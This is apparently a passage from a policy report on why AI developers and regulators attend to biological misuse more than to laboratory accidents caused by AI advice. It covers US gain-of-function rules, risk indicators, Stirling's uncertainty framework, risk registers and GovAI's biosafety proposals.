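It's hard to see why OpenAI's "net new" test would exclude more frequent laboratory accidents if it can include more frequent attacks. Accidents and bioterrorism both predate AI, and OpenAI's "High" threshold is about more frequent attacks with known agents. The test works better for separating accidents that AI makes possible, such as one caused by an amateur who could never have grown a virus without it, from accidents that would happen anyway, such as a hospital technician pricking herself with a needle.

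Developers may also feel more responsible for helping an attacker than for misleading a technician. The safeguards OpenAI describes are consistent with this. They address what it calls two of the main ways harm can occur: a malicious user exploits the model, or a "misaligned" model causes harm by itself. Neither description covers an honest technician who gets a wrong answer from an ordinary model.

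It isn't obvious that responsibility should work this way. An attacker chooses to use the model's help to kill people, and we usually think that such a choice takes some of the blame away from whoever supplied the tool. A technician who follows a model's bad advice in good faith has a simpler complaint against the developer, because the product was faulty. Still, the public would probably blame a developer far more for one attack with a thousand victims than for a thousand separate infections, few of which anyone would trace to a chatbot. If so, developers would escape blame for accidents because nobody had recorded AI's part in them, which makes responsibility only partly a rival explanation to measurability.

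### Security officials and their priorities

Security officials may have directed attention to misuse before anyone had a metric for it. According to Righetti, national security concerns prompted many developers to promise, including to the White House in 2023, that they would test their models' biological capabilities. American officials were already warning DNA suppliers about customers with ill intent in 2009. On this account, people were worried about attackers before they paid for uplift trials.

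Security agencies still have a direct role in biological policy. NTI explains that under the November 2026 rules on synthetic DNA, approved screening services will report suspicious orders straight to federal authorities such as the FBI. OpenAI also takes advice from the US government on which risks to track, where it considers this appropriate.

This explanation does not easily account for the main recent American policy on dangerous research, which deals largely with accidents. The president's national security adviser had a formal role in writing that policy.

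### The May 2025 order and what followed

AI developers might reasonably leave accidents to the bodies that already regulate laboratories. In the United States, those bodies have recently become stricter. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which told officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, cut off such work in countries including China, and write a new policy within 120 days. An earlier policy had been due to take effect the next day, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

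That June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, issued a notice on terminating or suspending projects, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy, reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

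The new policy was issued in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible microbe, if this could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline projects. Scientists who find that their work may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and the earlier suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place.

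The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. A project needs review if scientists with relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The government gives a surge in hospital admissions as one example of serious harm, but does not specify a number of deaths. It therefore based an expensive ban on expert judgement, although experts' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of millions.

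Porter's theory implies that a regulator would find this difficult without a powerful patron, and here the patron was the president. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also notes that the policy came out while members of Congress were still arguing over whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. That suspected accident probably did more to bring about the ban than any data on how often accidents happen.

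Scientists have criticised the policy's vagueness. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but he worries that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, 虎嗅网 reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that he would rather the government paid for safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). However, Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of case-by-case review because no list of banned experiments could cover everything scientists might try.

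Unlike the ban, another proposal might help a technician who catches *Salmonella*. In August 2026, NIH published a draft that would extend its biosafety rules from research with genetically engineered material to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the rules would apply throughout any institution that receives NIH money, including to projects that NIH does not fund. Institutions would have to report confirmed or potential laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community and any incident in a high-containment laboratory, according to NIH's table of changes (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

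All this makes a developer's focus on misuse easier to defend. But misuse already had regulators too, including the Federal Select Agent Program and the police, and developers still worked to stop attackers themselves.

The existing bodies also regulate laboratories rather than chatbots. The July policy covers plans to make a dangerous microbe designed on a computer, but it bans purely computational work only if foreign "entities of concern" are involved. For AI, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments. A university may be held responsible for a technician's procedures, but nobody in this system has to check the advice she gets from a model.

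### Risks that break the pattern

If measurability alone determined attention, institutions would act on the risks they can measure and ignore the rest. The table sorts six risks by whether anyone has an accepted test or number for them. A risk counts as "acted on" if OpenAI includes it in its Preparedness Framework or a government restricts work because of it.

| | Acted on | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|
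| Measured | Help for novices who want biological weapons | Persuasion; unsafe laboratory advice |
| Not measured | Nuclear weapons; escapes of enhanced pathogens | Infections caused by AI advice |

Persuasion is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. OpenAI nevertheless dropped it from the framework, explaining that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed societal solutions. Neither reason was about measurement, although a change of opinion is arguably a poor proxy for damage to an election. The company still deals with persuasion under other policies.

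Nuclear risk, by contrast, is hard to measure. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It adds that a would-be bomb maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. Yet it gives research on nuclear harms priority because it expects them to be "of substantially greater severity", and it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons. It still places nuclear risk in a lower category than biology. The lack of a good test may be one reason, but the physical barriers are another.

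Severity predicts the columns of this table better than measurability does. All three risks on the left could kill thousands of people. The three on the right probably would not, at least on OpenAI's view of persuasion. However, six cases are very few, and some were chosen because they fit the measurability explanation poorly. Severity is also not a fully independent test, because OpenAI itself decides which harms are severe.

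### When controls on misuse prevent accidents

Attention to misuse may also reduce accidents, as in the multitask model when work on one task makes another easier. Some biological safeguards serve both purposes without extra work. A benchtop DNA machine covered by the new American rules must refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, which might stop a terrorist or a student who has made an honest mistake. The ban on gain-of-function funding also addresses both risks, because nobody can steal or accidentally release a virus that was never made.

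Limits on access reduce the two risks less evenly. Suppose 20 people each handle a dangerous virus for 100 hours a year, or 2,000 hours in all. If the laboratory removes ten of them and halves the work, it halves both the number of possible thieves and the hours in which somebody could be infected. If the remaining ten take over all 2,000 hours, only the number of possible thieves is halved. Accidents might then fall if those ten are the most skilful, or rise if they are overworked.

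Many accidents also involve people whom misuse safeguards are not meant to stop. Checking DNA orders would not have helped the people exposed through unregistered hospital laboratories, nor would it help a trained virologist who follows a model's bad advice.

Even controls on materials have gaps. According to 王, Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. The rules also apply only to new benchtop machines. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use.

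### Did metrics create the focus or reinforce it?

The available dates suggest that metrics did not create the focus on misuse. Officials worried about biological attackers, and developers promised to test whether their models could help them, before anyone had run a large uplift trial. If measurements had created developers' concern, the weak result of the trial by Hong and colleagues should also have reduced it, although newer models gave developers a reason to stay cautious.

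It is more plausible that metrics reinforce a focus that has other causes. OpenAI's tiers for the EU are the clearest example, and the concentration on novices within misuse research is another. In both cases, people had already decided to worry about biological harm, and the tests they could run then narrowed what they looked at. But OpenAI may also have thought most accidents were too small to need a tier, in which case it would have left them out even with a good test.

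Internal records could help to settle whether measurability or severity explains the focus on misuse. If members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group once proposed a threshold for laboratory safety, the group's minutes might show why the proposal failed. They would support the measurability explanation if members objected that nobody could test for the problem, or the severity explanation if members objected that too few people would die.

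Comparing developers would also be useful, particularly if some do not require a risk to be measurable. The comparison would have to account for copying, since OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's.

A good accident metric would provide a better test. Suppose researchers developed a trusted measure of how AI advice affects exposures, and it showed a substantial increase. If developers then added a threshold for laboratory safety, with no major outbreak or new law to prompt them, the lack of a metric would probably explain why they hadn't added one earlier. If they revised their frameworks several times without adding one, severity or one of the other explanations would look more likely. The result would be harder to interpret if developers had paid for the measure themselves, because they would have been worried about accidents before the measure existed.

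## Ways to govern a risk that has no good metric

Nobody has measured how AI affects laboratory accidents, but developers and regulators do not have to wait for a figure. They can build a measure, act without one, change what their rules require when a measure is missing, or do all three at once. A trial might take a year to produce a number, while a filter on an air vent works as soon as it is installed.

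### Accident measures in an uplift trial

Researchers who repeated the trial by Hong and colleagues could also record unsafe steps, exposures and dangerous omissions in the advice that participants followed.

Biosafety officers would first agree on a list of unsafe steps, such as opening a culture outside the ventilated cabinet or touching a phone with a dirty glove. Cameras would film the benches, and reviewers who did not know which group a participant belonged to would mark each one they saw.

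Exposures are harder to count because the materials are harmless and nobody should fall ill. In some sessions, participants could handle a fluorescent dye in place of the virus. Staff would then check their hands, sleeves and faces for dye under ultraviolet light.

To find omissions, reviewers would compare each participant's protocol with the precautions the same procedure would need if the virus were dangerous. They should do this for both groups, because a YouTube video can also leave out a precaution such as using disinfectant. In the AI group, reviewers would also check the chat logs to see whether the model failed to mention a precaution or the participant ignored it.

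In a trial of the same size, each group would complete about 2,800 sessions. If one session in 1,000 led to an exposure, each group would have about three, too few to compare. Unsafe steps should be more common. Suppose they occur in 10% of the internet group's sessions. A careless participant will tend to be careless every week, so suppose also that each group's sessions provide only as much information as about 700 independent ones. The trial would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% with AI, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise to 12%.

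The extra records would be fairly cheap. If one reviewer can watch four benches at once, reviewing 5,600 four-hour sessions would take 5,600 hours and cost $280,000 at $50 an hour. Checking 1,000 protocols for 15 minutes each at $100 an hour would add $25,000. These rates are guesses, but the total is about 16% of the $1.9 million that METR estimates the original trial cost.

Participants who know they are on camera may work more carefully than usual, and supervisors would have to step in if they saw real danger. The results would also apply only to beginners, although many of the infected workers in Canada's reports were experienced.

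### Leading and lagging indicators

A trial gives a result for one point in time, but a laboratory manager needs to know each month whether the safeguards still work. Managers of chemical plants have the same problem, because a plant can go decades without an explosion and still be dangerous.

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends using two kinds of indicator for each safeguard. A leading indicator is a routine check that people are doing the work the safeguard depends on. A lagging indicator counts the times the safeguard failed, including those when nobody was hurt.

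The guide's worked example is a site that stores chemicals such as acetone and sulphuric acid in 160 tanks. Its managers could track maintenance using the share of critical equipment inspections that staff complete on schedule and the number of unexpected leaks from hoses, pumps, valves and tanks. They also decide how far a leading indicator can slip before they intervene, rather than leaving this to the person who does the inspections.

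The two indicators can disagree. If the leading indicator is poor but nothing leaks, the Health and Safety Executive thinks managers are probably measuring the wrong activity. They might be counting how many staff have had induction training when safety depends on skill at one particular task. If inspections are on time but leaks continue, the safeguard itself probably doesn't work. These diagnoses assume that leaks are fairly common. A small laboratory that skips maintenance for a year and has no infections may just have been lucky.

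In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is muddled. The British guide, for instance, treats an alarm that fails a scheduled test as a leading indicator in one place and a lagging one in another. Hopkins finds it more useful to ask whether an indicator counts safety work done, failures found during that work, or failures in use. He considers failures in use the best evidence because each one brings the plant closer to a major accident. In his view, managers should turn to earlier warning signs only when failures in use are too rare to give a meaningful rate.

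On this view, the right indicator depends on the size of the organisation. A country can track infections among all its laboratory workers, but a single laboratory may go years without one, so it could count how often a cabinet's airflow fails during use. If such failures are also rare, it could count the cabinets that fail their yearly test. The share of cabinets tested on time would be a last resort, because a laboratory could test every cabinet on schedule and find half of them faulty.

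People may manipulate any of these figures once their pay or reputation depends on them. Hopkins thinks measures of safety work are the easiest to manipulate. A manager who has to train more people can shorten the course in good conscience, whereas understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty. But staff can easily leave out a failure that only they have seen, so an automatic log of airflow alarms is safer than a tally they fill in themselves.

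AI developers could manipulate an accident measure too. If regulators judged a model on how often it mentioned precautions, its developer could train it to attach the same warning to every answer. The score would rise while users learned to skip the warning, as Goodhart's law predicts. Researchers would have to check the score periodically against what people do in the lab.

### Stirling's four kinds of incomplete knowledge

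Sometimes nobody can build a good indicator because people have no firm basis for estimating probabilities or disagree about which outcomes matter. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, the science policy researcher Andy Stirling (2012) uses these two problems to distinguish four conditions and matches different methods to each.

| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | Suitable methods |
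|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Agreed | Known | Multiply probability by magnitude and compare the options |
| Uncertainty | Agreed | No firm basis | Scenarios, ranges, sensitivity tests, decision rules such as least regret |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Known | Multicriteria mapping, interactive modelling, scenario workshops |
| Ignorance | Partly unknown | No firm basis | Reversible, flexible and varied choices; open public debate |

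A hospital laboratory that has recorded its needle injuries for years faces risk in this strict sense. The chance that an altered flu virus will escape and spread looks more like uncertainty, since Fouchier and his critics feared the same outcome but disagreed enormously about its probability. Ambiguity can remain even after the event, as when two people agree that AI caused ten minor infections and sped up a vaccine but disagree about whether that was acceptable. Ignorance covers accidents that nobody has thought of.

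One way to decide when the likelihood of harm is unknown is to compare the largest regret each option could bring and choose the option where it is smallest. Regret here is the gap between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. Suppose a funder can pay $2 million for a sealed room that would prevent any leak from an automated laboratory, and a leak would cost $10 million. If the funder pays and no leak would have happened anyway, its regret is $2 million. If it doesn't pay and there is a leak, it loses $10 million when it could have spent $2 million, so its regret is $8 million. The funder should therefore pay for the room. It doesn't need to know how likely a leak is to decide this, but it does need to know what a leak would cost. If the damage were below $4 million, it should not pay.

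In a 2010 *Nature* article, Stirling described using multicriteria mapping to deal with ambiguity. Each adviser scores the options against several criteria and weights the criteria, and the analyst shows how the ranking depends on those scores and weights. Civil servants told him that such results on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use", but the minister responsible welcomed them. Stirling was describing his own method, so his account is only modest evidence that it works. He also points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates even though its reports explain where members disagreed.

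For decisions made under ignorance, Stirling suggests asking how easily people could reverse a choice if it turned out badly. A laboratory that automates one stage at a time, and keeps staff who can still do the work by hand, could undo the change more easily than one that replaces all its staff at once.

Some statisticians would reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, an article on synthetic biology, summarises the Bayesian view that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. A regulator who funds one safeguard and not another acts as if she had probabilities in mind, so she may as well write them down.

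That is a good argument against refusing to estimate anything, but Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty. He argues that experts will assign different ones, and that no calculation can combine them into a single objective answer. He cites 63 studies on the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, yet their results varied by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

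His historical argument is weaker because it relies on warnings that proved right. He notes that early warnings about ozone depletion, "mad cow" disease and hormone-disrupting chemicals came from outside formal risk assessment, but a fair test would also count the false alarms.

### Rules that need no accident rate

A regulator who understands how a hazard causes harm can often require a precaution without knowing how common the harm is. Under containment standards, for example, air should flow into a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes and pass through a filter on its way out. An inspector can check the airflow with a pressure gauge and test the filter, even if the laboratory has never had an infection.

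A regulator can also set training requirements without knowing the accident rate. It could require each new worker, before working alone, to show a supervisor that she can disinfect a spill. Training is probably less reliable than a filter, because a maintained filter still works when everyone is in a hurry.

Accident data would still help regulators decide how strict to be. They could order every hospital laboratory to install the strongest containment available, which would prevent some infections but cost more than most hospitals could afford. Chan and colleagues recommend containment in proportion to the assessed risk, along with independent review and reporting duties. This is sensible when somebody has assessed the risk, but otherwise officials cannot tell what would be proportionate.

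### A register for unmeasured risks

Many organisations keep a risk register, a list that scores each risk, commonly by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, each rated from one to five. Managers look at the highest-scoring risks first. A risk that nobody can score tends to end up at the bottom of the list or be left off it. Giving it a three for both likelihood and severity would only hide the fact that nobody could score it.

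The organisation could instead list unmeasured risks separately and require something definite for each. An AI developer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A trained worker follows the model's advice and is exposed to a pathogen |
| Why there is no score | Nobody records when AI advice contributed to an exposure |
| Owner | The developer's head of biological safety |
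| Default safeguard | The model includes containment and disinfection steps in laboratory protocols |
| Review date | Six months from now |
| Evidence that would change the safeguard | A trial that counts unsafe steps, or several credible incident reports |

The safeguard stays in place until the owner gives a reason to change it, so the lack of a number is no longer a reason to do nothing. At the review, she might tighten it because of new incidents or drop it because users ignore the extra text. If she misses the review, the entry goes to the board.

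The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) already treats some uncertainties in a similar way. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* uses the term "unquantified uncertainties" for those that assessors consider relevant but cannot include in their overall figure. Some are unquantified because the question is badly defined, others because the assessors cannot judge how large the effect is. A register should distinguish these cases, since paying for research on a badly defined question would waste money.

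The owner also needs a reason to take the entry seriously. Hopkins describes a company whose chief executive gives each senior manager objectives, including some about safety. The chief executive rates their performance on a four-point scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all", and their pay depends on the rating. A developer could judge the owner of an unmeasured risk in the same way.

A register like this could fill up with far-fetched fears. *The Idea of Precaution*, an article on the ethics of regulating biotechnology, examines the thesis that people have a duty to prevent possible damage even if they know only that its probability is greater than zero. Almost any harm someone can describe meets that condition. The least-regret rule has much the same weakness, because anyone who imagines a $10 billion leak can use it to justify nearly any precaution. The costs also add up, since safeguards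 for 200 entries at $50,000 each per year would total $10 million a year.

The organisation can limit this by setting conditions for adding a risk to the list. Whoever proposes a risk should explain how it could cause harm, what the safeguard would cost, and what harm the safeguard might do, such as blocking a technician's question about a spill. Break-even analysis can then show how many infections the safeguard would have to prevent to be worthwhile. An expensive safeguard should also require independent review and expire unless someone renews the case for it. A determined advocate could still get a poorly supported risk onto the list but would have to keep defending it.

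### GovAI's biosafety agenda

GovAI gives three reasons for paying more attention to biosafety. The first is that accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm, in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. The Canadian and American counts support this for legitimate research. The second is that AI is enabling more people to attempt advanced biological work, which may raise the total number of accidents. This is plausible but untested. The third is that AI may spread the work to "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the edges of the usual safety rules. This would be the hardest to check, because most of these people would not appear in existing records.

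GovAI sees biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence that still includes work against attackers. One reason is that training and near-miss reporting can expose people working outside the rules. GovAI prioritises four measures, which differ in how much they depend on good data.

One option is to require biosafety certification or similar assurances from anyone who wants access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. A developer could start with certificates that laboratories already hold, so it would not need an accident rate. But it would have to decide which models are risky enough to restrict, and uplift tests are the obvious way to do that. The scheme would then not cover a technician who gets bad advice from an ordinary chatbot. Grey-zone users who could not get a certificate might also turn to models that anyone can download. NTI also notes that limiting access may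 make it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do.

GovAI's proposed registry of AI-related incidents and near misses depends most on data, since its purpose is to collect them. It would need a count of laboratory activity to calculate accident rates, but a single report can be useful without that count. If a technician reports that a model recommended a disinfectant that does not kill the microbe she was handling, the developer can correct the advice and warn other users.

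GovAI would build the registry on existing schemes such as the Federal Select Agent Program, but it is uncertain how well that programme works. *Catching bugs* (2023), a study by the policy research institute IAPS of the programme's lessons for AI, describes its conclusions about the programme's success as its authors' own judgements.

A registry also fails if people are afraid to use it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 near misses a year and reports 50. If a regulator then penalises laboratories that report more than 40, the laboratory may report only 20 the next year, and the regulator will see a 60% improvement that hasn't happened. Failing to report is especially dangerous in biology. *Reporting All Biosafety Errors Could Improve Labs Worldwide*, an article by biosafety professionals in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that symptoms may take days or weeks to appear after an infection,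 whereas everyone notices an explosion.

The registry could reduce this fear by keeping reports away from the officials who impose penalties. American pilots, for example, can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that licenses them. Automatic records would also help, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, recommends that systems record AI's contributions to scientific work instead of relying on scientists to disclose them. An investigator could then learn that a chatbot had written a protocol even if the technician never mentioned it, but the records would not show that she had pricked her finger.

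GovAI also wants insurers, grant makers and investors to consider biosafety standards before they commit money. An insurer needs loss data to set an accurate premium, but even without that data it can refuse to cover a laboratory that fails an inspection. Investors could influence privately funded research, which American oversight largely misses, according to Batalis. However, an insurer mainly cares about the claims it might have to pay, so a policy that pays out at most $10 million gives it little reason to worry about whether an outbreak stays local or becomes a pandemic.

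The remaining priority is to set physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. These standards depend least on accident data. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design, combines filters, ultraviolet sterilisation and controlled air pressure with enforced decontamination and robots that clean themselves between tasks. Engineers can test each of these measures before an accident happens.

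GovAI would include stop conditions, which halt an experiment until somebody has reviewed it. These conditions need numbers, such as the air pressure at which the robots must stop, but engineers can work those out from the design of the room. The conditions also depend on sensors that detect the problem. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that a monitor that misses a hazard does not make the equipment safe, and that automatic limits cannot cover hazards their designers left out. A pressure alarm will not go off when a robot puts a sample in the wrong incubator, so the standards would also have to require a person to check the work at set intervals.
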